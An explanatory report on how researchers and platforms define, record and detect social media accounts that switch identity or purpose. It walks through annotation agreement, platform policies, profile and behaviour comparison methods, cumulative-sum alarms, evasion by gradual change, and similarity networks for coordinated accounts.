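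In Taiwan, Meta worked backwards from the websites rather than from the harmless posts on the deal pages, which would have been a poor place to start. It compared newly registered domains with patterns associated with the imitated brand, and identified some before anyone had used them on its platforms. It then traced where the domains appeared and found thousands more connected accounts, pages and other domains on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

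Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ backdoor largely by luck. He was testing database software when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first compromised release and before most stable versions of Linux had adopted it. Jia Tan's record of contributions had not aroused suspicion, and a more efficient backdoor might have gone undetected for much longer.

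Users of The Great Suspender noticed that the version in Chrome's store did not match any release in its public code. The XZ package also differed from its public repository, but such packages often contain automatically generated files that are missing from the repository, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

Researchers found the traded accounts by watching the sellers. This can identify an account before its new owner uses it, but only if the seller names the account in the advertisement. Sellers did so in 30% of the public listings that Beluri and colleagues collected, and almost never on the dark web.

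## Defining a switch and keeping the records that show it

Few operators announce which account they are about to use, so an investigator usually has to recognise a switch from the account itself. That requires a definition of a switch and a record of what the account used to be.

### What counts as misleading repurposing

Elmas and colleagues define misleading repurposing as changing an account substantially, so that it represents a new identity or purpose, while misleading the public about its history. They turn this definition into conditions an annotator can check against two snapshots of a profile, taken before and after the change.

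A switch has to make the account look like something else, usually through a new name and handle. The new identity or purpose has to be recognisable and unrelated to the old one. Elon Musk once renamed himself "Lorde Edge" and gave his location as "Trollheim", but this does not count because it was a joke and the account was still his. A visitor also must not be able to tell from the current profile what the account was before. Hackers who renamed Burger King's account "McDonald's" wrote in the description that McDonald's had just bought it "because the whopper flopped", so the account's past was still obvious.

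That last condition can exclude changes that mislead readers. In 2019 the press office of Britain's Conservative Party renamed its Twitter account "FactCheckUK". Elmas and colleagues don't count this change, because the description and background image still identified the party. But Twitter showed the name beside every post and the description only on the profile, so many readers would have seen what looked like a fact-checking service.

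A switch can count without causing harm. For example, a page of cat videos that becomes a fitness page counts if its operator hides the page's past, even if the fitness advice is excellent.

The researchers reached these verdicts on harder cases:

| Change | Misleading repurposing? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe marries and becomes Jane Brown | No | She is the same person |
| @POTUS passes to a new US president | No | The handover is public |
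| Windows Phone becomes Lumia | Unsure | Outsiders can't easily tell a rebrand from a new company |
| A page of philosophy quotes becomes a page of inspiring quotes | No | The subject has barely changed |
| An account named "FOR SALE" becomes John Doe | Yes | Somebody has probably bought it |
| A gamer takes a new pseudonym but plays the same game | Unsure | It may or may not be the same person |
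| Jenna the traveller becomes Jenna Abrams, political enthusiast | No | The supposed person is the same |

A hobby page that turns political counts as a switch if a new owner renames it, rewrites the description and leaves no trace of the hobby, but not if the page keeps its name and starts posting about an election.

Jenna Abrams is an example of purpose overloading, as are the 43 Russian accounts mentioned earlier. Those accounts acquired political slogans and matching personal traits, such as being Christian or Black. A good reason to leave such accounts out of the definition is that real people also become interested in politics, and two snapshots of a profile cannot distinguish a genuine convert from an invented one.

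But leaving them out removes some of the most patient operators from the count. Forty-three is also a minimum, since the researchers examined only accounts that had changed their handle. Because purpose overloading is labelled as a negative, a detector trained on these labels will tend not to flag it. Anyone looking for influence operations would do better to label it separately.

Cuevas and colleagues wrote a definition for YouTube that depends less on judging purpose. A channel counts as repurposed if its new handle and title have no perceivable association with the old ones. Its description must also not mention the former identity, repeat any of the old text or link to any of the same places. A change from @HealthReporter to @TheHealthReporter doesn't count. If the new handle is @247News, the annotator looks for other signs of continuity. A new kind of video can support the finding but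 is not enough alone.

This definition is easier to apply, but it leads to different errors. It would count a company that rebrands without mentioning its old name as repurposed, and it would miss an operator who repurposes an account but leaves one old link in the description.

### How well annotators agree

Elmas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

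kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two of the researchers judged 200 handle changes by accounts that Twitter had tied to state operations, with a kappa of 0.8. Half of the cases were positive, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.8 means they agreed on roughly 90%. That is good agreement, but the sample was easier than real work because one researcher had already labelled the accounts and passed on 100 positives and 100 negatives, leaving out the cases he or she found unclear.

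Popular accounts were harder to judge. The same two people labelled 1,000 accounts with at least 5,000 followers, all of which an early detector had flagged for drastic changes. Their kappa was 0.66 when "unsure" counted as an answer and 0.81 when they dropped the unsure cases. When a student who had no part in the research joined as a third annotator, kappa fell to 0.46 and 0.63. After the two researchers discussed their differences, they were still unsure about 278 accounts and disagreed about 33, together almost a third of the sample.

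Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question. The annotators had to decide whether an account seemed to have a new owner or had "rebranded itself substantially". Under a literal reading, every corporate rebrand counts as a yes, although the researchers later decided to mark rebrands as unsure.

Anyone assessing a detector should therefore ask what happened to the cases labeled "unsure". Dropping them makes the annotators look more reliable, and probably makes the detector look more accurate too, because the accounts that remain are the clear ones. It is safer to keep "unsure" as a label, have two people judge each case separately, and report their agreement with and without those cases.

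### What the platforms forbid

Annotators may find a switch that breaks no platform rule. The large platforms mostly forbid selling an account or lying about who runs it, and say much less about changing what it posts about.

Facebook came closest to a direct ban on switching purpose. Its *Pages, Groups, and Events* (2022) barred name changes that would "substantially change the Page's subject matter", but it did not cover a page that changed its subject and kept its name.

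Meta's main rule on deception has since narrowed. Earlier versions of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy barred people from using inauthentic accounts and pages to deceive users about the "identity, purpose, or origin" of whoever they represented. Meta also banned deception about who owned or controlled a page, and one version covered building an audience while misleading people about a page's purpose. The current rule lists only identity and origin. Elmas and colleagues had noted that the older wording closely resembled their own definition.

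The change makes little difference to an operation that relies on invented people or fake local media, since those are still false identities. It matters more when the owner is real, because someone who builds a recipe page under their own name and then starts using it for propaganda hasn't obviously deceived anyone about identity or origin.

X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy mentions "repurposing an already-existing account" only as a way to get around a suspension. Facebook's *Making Pages More Transparent and Accountable* (2019) had described the same problem, with people continuing the work of a removed page through other pages they already managed.

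X bans users from collecting likes on a post and then editing it to serve a different purpose, such as turning a question about pancakes and waffles into an advertisement for investment tips. It has no equally explicit rule against changing the purpose of a whole account, though it could act against the operator for using a fake persona or a misleading profile. X also bans "relationship/trust-building schemes" as a scam tactic, but there is little evidence that a friendly account is part of one until somebody asks for money.

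Rules on sales are clearer. Meta's *Spam* policy bans buying, selling or exchanging accounts, pages, groups or administrator roles. It does allow an owner to give a page to another interested user if nothing of value is exchanged, so a new administrator is not proof of a sale. X bans both sales and transfers.

TikTok's terms forbid buying and selling accounts, but Mantzarlis (2026), in *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, found more than 2,000 accounts for sale in one WhatsApp group over five months. Cuevas and colleagues say only that unofficial sales of YouTube accounts "likely" break YouTube's guidelines.

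Platforms address hidden ownership mainly through rules against false identity. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy lists "repeated or significant changes to identity details" as one sign of misrepresentation. Facebook may also ask for more information about a profile that is shared by several people, or one left empty and dormant for a long time, and then restrict it.

TikTok bans accounts that "mislead or try to manipulate our platform", according to a copy of its guidelines kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to platform rules. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* covers channels that pretend to be someone else's, such as the fake Tesla channels. It wouldn't cover a sports channel that becomes an invented news outlet, because that channel isn't impersonating anybody.

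An investigator who has proved a switch will therefore often have to prove something else, such as a sale, a false identity or a link to a suspended account.

### What to record

The most important record to keep is the account's permanent ID, which on YouTube is "UC" followed by 22 characters. An investigator who files accounts by handle will lose track of an account that changes its handle when it switches, and may later find a stranger using the old handle.

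The records under that ID include dated copies of the account's name, handle, description, links, location and language, along with its post and follower counts. Elmas and colleagues gave their annotators most of these details, plus the language of the tweets and the app the account used most often to tweet.

An account's post count is worth saving because a drop in it shows that posts were deleted, even if nobody kept copies. Elmas and colleagues found the deletions described earlier by comparing each account's tweet count before and after the handle change. The count had fallen in 32% of repurposings, against 5% of other handle changes. Some of the other repurposed accounts may also have deleted tweets but posted enough new ones between snapshots to hide the loss.

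Wiping an account can also leave a gap at the start of its history. The Stanford investigators became suspicious of accounts whose first visible tweet came at least three years after their creation date. On YouTube, Cuevas and colleagues measured the average age of the oldest visible video on each channel. It was about 20 months for channels repurposed after going on sale, 66 months for repurposed channels in their wider sample, and 132 months for channels that had not been repurposed. The researchers suggest that buyers favour channels that look established without being very old. Deleting early videos would produce the same pattern, and the researchers could not see deletions made between their only two visits to the wider sample, about three months apart.

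Dormancy is hard to measure from an incomplete archive. Elmas and colleagues found that state-linked accounts were more likely to have been inactive for a long time before a repurposing than before another handle change, but popular accounts showed no such difference. They measured dormancy as the time between two archived snapshots, and their archive held only 1% of tweets, so an account that posted occasionally could look dormant. Anyone monitoring accounts directly can avoid this problem by saving the date of every post.

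Follower counts are more useful for choosing which accounts to check than for determining what happened to them. Among the state-linked accounts, those that were repurposed averaged 14,007 followers beforehand, compared with 6,579 for the others. Popular accounts showed a similar gap, with averages of 327,431 and 139,237. But the archive captured active, popular accounts more often, so it was also more likely to record changes to them. On YouTube, the number of subscribers did not predict repurposing.

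How often to save a copy depends on how fast operators work. On channels listed for sale, the new handle, title and description typically appeared over about 36 hours, so a daily copy might catch a change halfway that a weekly copy would show only once finished. Recording when an account disappears is also useful. When Cuevas and colleagues rechecked their 1.4 million channels, 3.3% no longer returned any data, and their estimate leaves out any that had switched and then vanished.

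Platforms can record who owns or administers an account, which outsiders can rarely do. The most useful records are changes of administrator, login country and device, with the date of each change.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Facebook keeps a log of old names and tells the followers of popular accounts and pages when a name changes. Reddit avoids the problem by not letting people change account names. Instagram had an "About this account" page before X introduced its own, according to Engadget's *X rolls out 'About this account' feature that displays a profile's country*.

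Besides the location and the number of username changes, the page on X gives the account's creation date and the date of the latest username change, according to NDTV. It doesn't list the old usernames. A reader can see that an account changed its handle in March but not that it used to post horoscopes. The date is more useful to someone who saved an earlier copy of the profile. Changing only the display name and description doesn't increase the count of username changes.

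BBC News' *Facebook bans the sale of community groups* describes a west London group, nearly all of whose 25,000 members left in protest after learning that the person running it had sold it. The case suggests that followers who stay with repurposed accounts may do so partly because nobody has told them about the change, though members of a local group probably care more about who runs it than followers of a meme page do. Cuevas and colleagues recommend that YouTube notify subscribers when a large channel changes its identity, and let people inspect its old handles and titles.

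Researchers who need more than this depend on archives and the platforms' cooperation. Elmas and colleagues' Twitter archive covered September 2011 to June 2020, so it doesn't include later switches. Cuevas and colleagues had approval to use YouTube's research programme, but the access key didn't work until their study period was over, so they used YouTube's ordinary public interface, a common downloading tool and old copies from the Internet Archive.

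In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. They apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, as the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. For internal data, a national regulator must first vet them and their project. This route opened on 29 October 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

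Internal data could include complete name histories, deletion counts and changes of administrator, the records outsiders most lack. But vetted access is only for research on systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), so a study of scams aimed at Americans might not qualify. Researchers also get only the data that is necessary and proportionate, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* from HAKOM, the Croatian regulator.

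The process for giving vetted researchers access to platform data was still at an early stage in May 2026, when the European Commission met platforms and regulators to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Even with a legal right to access, researchers can't get records that a platform didn't keep.

### The privacy objection

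These records can also expose people who had good reasons to change their accounts. Someone who has fled a repressive government or a violent partner may want to keep an account but drop the name. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) objects that X published users' locations without meaningful consent. Users can show a region instead of a country, but there appears to be no way to hide the location entirely. X was also developing a warning for accounts that connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. Exiled journalists and activists are among those most likely to need a VPN.

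Publishing everyone's location is hard to justify as a way to detect switches, because it revealed few changes of purpose. The location can also be wrong when somebody has been travelling. The number and date of username changes are more relevant to a switch and reveal much less about a person.

Old names are riskier because, as Elmas and colleagues warn, someone could use parts of their method to unmask a pseudonymous user whose account once carried a real name. They advise people who want anonymity to start a new account, which means giving up their followers. The researchers tried to limit this risk in their own study by including only state-linked accounts and accounts with at least 5,000 followers. They also labelled the data without crowd workers and published IDs only for accounts that Twitter had already exposed.

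A follower threshold makes sense because a switch can do more harm when the audience is large, but it doesn't protect an exiled journalist with 50,000 followers. Platforms could reduce the risk further by reserving complete name histories for their own investigators and vetted researchers. They could also record how many posts an account deleted, such as 4,000, but not the posts themselves, so that people can still erase what they once wrote.

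Telling followers about a name change reveals less than publishing the old names, because the followers could already see the old name. But it doesn't help people who follow the account later, and most of Blacks4DTrump's followers arrived after its first switch.

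## Measuring change in a single account

Once investigators have dated copies of an account, they can measure how much it has changed. One method compares earlier and later versions of the profile. Another compares the account's activity from one period to the next. A third adds up small differences as they arrive and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold. All three assume that a switch in purpose changes an account more than ordinary events in the owner's life do.

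### Comparing two profiles

Elmas and colleagues built their detector on edit distance, the number of single characters somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Long texts take more edits than short ones, so the researchers divided by length:

normalised edit distance = edits needed ÷ length of the longer text.

The distance ranges from 0, for identical texts, to 1, when the number of edits equals the number of characters in the longer text. Turning "Jane Doe" into "Jane Brown" takes four edits, and the longer name has ten characters, so the distance is 0.4.

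The simplest version of the detector checks only accounts that have changed their handle. It flags an account if the distance between the old and new names is above 0.721 and the distance between the old and new descriptions is above 0.742. A decision tree (a program that learns a short series of yes-or-no tests) picked these cut-offs from labelled examples.

Comparing names letter by letter is a crude way to tell identities apart. "John Doe" and "Rich Roe" are different people, but the distance between them is only 0.625 because short names share letters by chance. "Windows Phone" and "Lumia" score the maximum of 1, although that change was a rebrand. Also requiring a new description avoids flagging some honest name changes, but it can't detect a switch that the name test missed.

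This rule achieved an F1 of 92.3% on accounts that Twitter had tied to state operations, but it did worse on popular accounts. The researchers labelled 1,000 of the popular accounts it flagged, judging 562 to be repurposed and 127 not. They report a precision of 81.5%, which excludes the undecided cases. If none of those accounts were repurposed, precision would be 56%. They give no recall for this group because they labelled only accounts that the rule had already flagged.

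The gap arises because a state-linked account that rewrites its whole profile has nearly always been repurposed, while plenty of ordinary users do so for their own reasons. Elmas and colleagues noticed that honest users tend to leave some trace of their old identity, such as an old handle or an email address. To detect these traces, they added features for the longest sequence that the old and new profiles share, the number and proportion of words they have in common, and their similarity in meaning, measured with a language model.

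They also tried adding writing style and profile metadata (location, website, picture, follower and post counts, and time between snapshots). For style, they used a language model to turn the tweets from before and after the handle change into lists of numbers that a classifier could use.

To compare these versions on popular accounts, the researchers used AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen repurposed account a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 50%. Unlike precision, AUC doesn't depend on the base rate.

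| What the detector uses | F1, state-linked accounts | AUC, popular accounts | Innocent popular accounts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edit distances only, retrained | 94.0% | 78.5% | 55.1% |
| Edit distances and traces | 92.8% | 88.4% | 37.4% |
| Edit distances, traces and metadata | 94.0% | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| Edit distances, traces and style | 95.1% | 83.1% | 42.1% |

Looking for traces of the old identity improved detection most where it was otherwise weakest. Adding style features raised the score on state-linked accounts but lowered it on popular ones, so choosing a detector by its results on known influence operations would have meant picking a worse one for ordinary users. The study also used the state-linked accounts to choose its algorithms and settings, which probably inflates their scores in the first column.

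Style alone was a poor signal, identifying only 57% of the repurposed state-linked accounts and 35.5% of the popular ones. Most of the state-linked accounts it caught were from China. The poor results may be due more to the data than to style, since the archive held only 1% of tweets. A platform with every post could test the idea more fairly.

The version with traces missed accounts with an empty description and treated stock phrases such as "Follow us" as evidence of continuity. It also wrongly flagged a page that changed names but kept sharing religious quotes, because the quotes came from different texts and had few words in common.

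Elmas and colleagues' detector flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts active in the first half of 2020, or about 7%. Because it flagged many innocent accounts in testing, these results are better treated as leads than as a count of accounts that switched purpose. The researchers advise having an expert check every flag. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended about a fifth of the flagged accounts, though possibly for other reasons.

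A large language model can now do the comparison directly. Cuevas and colleagues used GPT-4o on YouTube channels, and it missed only 3.8% of the repurposed ones. Such a model has an advantage over edit distance because it may have learned that Lumia was a Windows phone. But GPT-4o's false positive rate of 4.9% is not directly comparable with the 37.4% in the table. The YouTube test included channels with trivial handle changes, which are easy to classify as not repurposed, whereas the Twitter test contained only hard cases.

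### Turning behaviour into strings

Comparing profiles cannot reveal a change of purpose if the operator leaves the profile unchanged. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an account's behavior at different times.

The first step is to write the account's activity as a string of symbols, using a system called BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization). T stands for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. If NASA's account replies, then posts, then reposts, with long gaps between, the string is "p.T.r". A second string records what each post contains, such as text, links, hashtags, pictures or mentions of other users.

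The researchers next tried three ways of cutting the strings into segments: after every pause of more than an hour, after every week, and after every four actions. They then compared each segment either with the one just before it (adjacent comparison) or with everything before it (cumulative comparison).

They measured the difference between segments in two ways, the first of which is cosine distance. As *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) explains, BLOC can split a string into two-letter "words", which an analyst can then count. The segment TTrr contains TT, Tr and rr once each, while TTTT contains TT three times. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of counts, here 1 − 3 ÷ (√3 × 3), or 0.42. It ranges from 0, for segments with the same words in the same proportions, to 1, for segments with no words in common.

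The second measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens a file by finding repetition, so if two segments are alike, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Write C(x) for the compressed length of segment x, and C(xy) for the compressed length of x and y joined:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y).

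Suppose two segments compress to 40 and 44 bytes, and to 52 when joined. The distance is (52 − 40) ÷ 44, or 0.27, so the second segment added little new. If they compress to 40 and 46 bytes separately but 78 together, the distance is (78 − 40) ÷ 46, or 0.83, and the account has started doing something different.

This measure is weak when the segments differ greatly in length. Suppose a new segment compresses to 12 bytes, the account's whole history to 60, and the two together to 61. The new segment adds only one byte to the history, but the distance is (61 − 12) ÷ 60, or 0.82. A high value in cumulative comparison may therefore partly reflect how much history the account has.

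Finally, the researchers sort all of an account's distances into two histograms of ten bins each, one for actions and one for content. The classifier's only features are the heights of these 20 bars. It finds the labelled accounts with the most similar bars, between one and ten depending on the setting, and gives the new account the label most of them have.

Human accounts turned out to be fairly consistent, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots hardly changed at all and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same influence campaign tended to have similar histograms, which differed from one campaign to the next. The classifier's F1 scores, against those of established methods, were:

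| Test | Behaviour change | Other methods |
|---|---:|---|
| 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans | 0.86 | Botometer-v4: 0.92 |
| 32 influence campaigns (mean) | 0.88 | Synchronised activity: 0.76; shared hashtags: 0.56; shared reposts: 0.53 |
| One AI-driven botnet | 0.94 | Synchronised activity: 0.99; shared reposts: 0.99; shared hashtags: 0.34 |

Botometer-v4, a well-known bot detector, uses more than 1,000 features, so coming within 0.06 of its score with 20 is a respectable result. The behaviour-change method had the best score on 24 of the 32 influence campaigns. Its scores ranged from 0.71 on a campaign from Qatar to 1.00 on one from China and one from Venezuela. It did clearly worse than the best method where accounts reposted the same material. On a Spanish campaign, for example, it scored 0.81 and the shared-repost method scored 0.98.

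These results are good, but they don't show that the method can detect a switch. The accounts were labelled "bot" or "campaign member", with no record of whether or when they had switched purpose. The method could classify an account correctly because it was monotonous, which is nearly the opposite of switching purpose.

The campaign test was also easier than real work in two ways. First, it used equal numbers of guilty and innocent accounts. The average precision and recall that Ariyarathne and colleagues report imply a false positive rate of around 11%. At that rate, if only one account in 400 were guilty, about 2% of the flagged accounts would be guilty. Second, the researchers tested each account by holding it out and training on all the others, including the rest of its own campaign. This shows that the method can find more members of an already exposed campaign. It would probably do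 worse on a new one, since the histograms vary so much between campaigns.

The settings also affect the results. On the influence campaigns, F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 depending on how the researchers cut and compared the strings, and a different combination worked best in each of the three tests. The researchers report the best result for each test, so anyone who has to choose the settings in advance should expect slightly lower scores.

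A more basic problem is that a single switch barely changes these histograms. If an account has 50 adjacent pairs of segments and changes its behaviour completely once, halfway through, only one of the 50 distances is large, so the switch affects only 2% of the histogram. An account that always behaves erratically stands out much more. The histogram also discards the order of the distances, so it can't show when a switch happened. And the bot test used at most the latest 300 tweets from each account, so an account that switched before those tweets would show only its new behaviour.

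BLOC as used here also ignores what the posts are about. If a page shares one picture with a caption every morning, its BLOC string stays the same whether the picture shows a casserole or a politician. Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest adding topics in future work, and detecting a change of purpose would require them.

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested a simulated switch in *Beyond Content*, using data from Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. They recorded how often each user started a thread, commented, replied or waited in each of 12 situations, such as having just received a hostile reply. They then used these habits to generate artificial histories of 100 steps. Some histories changed abruptly from an ordinary user's habits to a troll's, while the control histories stayed ordinary throughout.

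When the first 10% of the history was ordinary, the behavioural classifier's median F1 was 90.1%. When half of it was, F1 fell to 86.1% and the results varied more. The F1 of a classifier that used the text of the posts fell less, from 88.1% to 86.6%. The behavioural classifier described each history as a whole and did not compare its beginning with its end, so the ordinary period diluted the evidence. The four-point fall is modest, but the simulation never made more than 60% of the history ordinary. An operator who spends two years building an audience and two weeks using it would dilute the evidence far more.

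### Checking each new post against the past

Earlier research on hacked accounts compared an account's new behaviour with its old behaviour. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues first presented a system called COMPA in 2013 and describe it in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015). COMPA learns an account's habits and scores each new message by how badly it fits them.

COMPA scores each new message on seven features: the hour, the app used to post, the language, the topic (judged by hashtags), the websites linked to, the people addressed, and whether those people are in the same local network. It needs at least ten earlier messages. Suppose an account has posted 12 messages in English and 9 in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new message in English scores 0 because English is at or above the average. One in Russian scores 1 because the account has never used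 Russian. One in German, which is below the average, scores 1 minus German's share of past messages, or 1 − 9/21 ≈ 0.57. COMPA then adds up the feature scores, weighting some more than others, and flags the message if the total passes a threshold.

COMPA would have caught four famous break-ins, including the one in 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report an explosion at the White House. That tweet came from Twitter's website instead of the agency's usual publishing tool, and it lacked the usual link. However, catching these four incidents proves little, because Egele and colleagues had set the threshold so that COMPA would catch them. A better test was the restaurant chain Chipotle, which faked a hack of its own account for publicity. COMPA did not raise an alarm, since the strange messages came through the chain's usual app and differed from its habits only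 in not mentioning other users.

COMPA raised too many alarms on ordinary accounts. Of 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter users, 4% had just posted a message that broke their own pattern, perhaps because they were trying a new app. Some large organisations broke their patterns more often. The Guardian's account did so in 47 of 100 messages, probably because several people ran it. Egele and colleagues therefore flagged ordinary accounts only when many of them posted similar messages that also broke their own patterns. This method flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts, and they judged that 3.6% of these were wrongly flagged.

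On Twitter, the app had by far the largest weight, 3.3, while topic had the smallest, 0.39. Those weights are much better suited to detecting a hack or a sale, where a stranger takes over, than an operator who turns their own account to propaganda, because that change would appear mainly in the topic and the links.

### Adding up small differences

One odd message is weak evidence, as COMPA's false alarms show, but six odd weeks in a row are much stronger evidence. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up such evidence. Page introduced it in 1954, according to *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). Factories use it to detect when a machine starts to drift.

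To use it on an account, an investigator needs a regular measure of how far the account is from its old behaviour, such as a cosine distance for each week. They also choose two numbers. The allowance is the amount of change to tolerate each week, and the alarm level is how much excess change may build up before somebody looks. The rule for updating the total is:

new total = old total + distance − allowance, or 0 if that is negative.

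Take an invented account with distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, an allowance of 0.4 and an alarm level of 1.0:

| Week | Distance | Distance minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | +0.40 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.35 | 1.05 |

The alarm goes off in week 6. If negative totals were not reset to zero, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero, and the operator could then post changed content for longer before the alarm went off. In the table, the total was last at zero after week 3, so the switch probably began in week 4.

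The distances have to be measured from the account's old behaviour, not from the week before, because the weeks after an abrupt switch resemble each other. Week-to-week distances might run 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.25, and the total would rise to 0.3 in week 4 and return to zero by week 6. The adjacent comparison that worked best on influence campaigns would therefore be a poor choice here.

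A lower alarm level shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. At 0.6, the alarm in the example would go off in week 5, but an honest user who spent two unusual weeks at a festival would also set it off. At 1.5, the festival-goer would not set it off, but if the distances stayed at 0.75, the alarm would not come until week 8. Two weeks may be most of the time in which an operation timed to an election is useful.

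*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, shows how large this trade can be. It compares a standard cumulative-sum test with a simple alarm that goes off when any one value is more than three standard deviations from normal (a standard deviation is the typical size of random fluctuations). The figures are the average number of measurements before an alarm:

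| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Simple alarm | Cumulative sum |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum is much faster at finding small changes but slightly slower at finding large ones, so people often run both methods, according to the chapter. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that the cumulative sum has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. But this result depends on knowing how the measurements behave before and after the change, and nobody knows in advance what an operator will do after a switch.

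If a platform measured a million honest accounts once a week, a false alarm every 465 measurements would mean about 2,150 false alarms a week. These figures assume random fluctuations around a steady average, but people's activity can shift when they go on holiday, change jobs or follow the World Cup. None of the studies of accounts described above tested a cumulative-sum alarm on real switches, so its performance on them is unknown.

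### Gradual change and mixed content

An operator who knows about these methods can change the account slowly to avoid detection. Security researchers call this "frog-boiling", after the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water warming. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes an attacker who always stays within the detector's rejection threshold and does the damage in small steps.

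An operator can evade profile comparison by changing the name in March and the description in May, so that neither pair of consecutive snapshots passes both of the tests that Elmas and colleagues set. Comparing the latest profile with the oldest saved copy would fix this, but it would also flag more honest people, who rewrite their profiles over the years. This comparison also wouldn't catch purpose overloading, because the persona keeps the same name.

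Slow change is also a problem for cumulative sums. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that the average delay is large when a change is faint. Suppose the political share of a recipe page's posts rises by five percentage points a week, and take that share as the distance from the page's old behaviour. With the same allowance of 0.4 and alarm level of 1.0, the sum stays at zero until week 9, and the alarm goes off in week 14, when 70% of the posts are political. If the operator stops at 30%, the alarm never goes off.

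Gradual change is even harder to detect if the detector keeps updating its baseline. Each week then differs from the last by only 0.05, and the page can become entirely political without ever adding to the total. Many systems do update their baselines, because people change. COMPA built its profiles from the last three days of messages or the last 400 tweets, whichever gave more. An investigator can keep a fixed baseline from the account's early months alongside the moving one, but this produces more false alarms about honest users whose posting has gradually changed.

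Mixing content is easier than changing slowly, and it exploits a weakness in COMPA. For links, hashtags and people addressed, COMPA scores a message 0 if the account used the same value in any of the messages COMPA learned from. An operator could therefore mention an election hashtag once among the recipes, and later posts with that hashtag would look normal. Behaviour strings can also miss mixed content, because a political post among the recipes can have the same symbols as the posts around it.

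Some operators behave like ordinary users. Schneider and colleagues found three accounts on Reddit's list of suspected Russian trolls that their classifier kept missing. Unlike most of the trolls, these accounts mostly replied to other people and rarely started threads, and their posts showed no clear sign of propaganda. Reddit may have listed them by mistake or had evidence such as shared devices. The researchers suggest they could have been cover accounts used for normal conversation, in which case there was no harmful behaviour to find.

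When an operator mixes content from the start, as the Iranian network of invented local media did, an investigator could compare its pages with genuine local news pages instead of with their own past. But this would show whether the pages are unusual, not whether they have changed.

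## Finding groups of accounts that change together

An operator may keep each account looking normal, but running fifty of them independently is a lot of work. Most operators save effort by reusing links, text, schedules or computers, so investigators look for accounts that share these. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of handle changes. One account changing its handle may mean nothing, but a group swapping handles in rotation is unlikely to be a coincidence.

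### Building a similarity network

Pacheco and colleagues' method starts with a guess about what an operator's accounts share. To test it, the investigator picks a trace, a kind of recorded activity that would reveal the similarity, such as links, hashtags, reposts, posting times or handles. The investigator then represents each account as a vector, a list of counts with one number for each link or hashtag.

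Two accounts that share something obscure are more suspicious than two that share something popular, so the investigator multiplies each count by a weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use

weight = ln(1 + *N* ÷ *n*),

where *N* is the number of accounts examined and *n* the number that used the item. Researchers call this kind of weighting TF-IDF.

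Take an invented population of 1,000 accounts. Half of them shared a storm warning, which gets a weight of ln 3, or 1.1. Only five accounts shared each of the other links, which get a weight of ln 201, or 5.3. Four of the accounts shared these links the following number of times:

| Account | Storm warning | Unknown news site | Bakery | Chess club |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
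| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The investigator compares each pair by cosine similarity, where a higher number means a closer match. Cosine similarity is one minus the cosine distance used earlier for single accounts.

| Pair | Raw counts | Weighted counts |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| A and C, A and D, C and D | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| B and C, B and D | 0.42 | 0.05 |

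On the raw counts, A looks more like C and D than like B, because A, C and D all kept sharing the storm warning. After weighting, A looks more like B. If the investigator keeps only ties stronger than 0.5, A and B stay connected, and C and D drop out.

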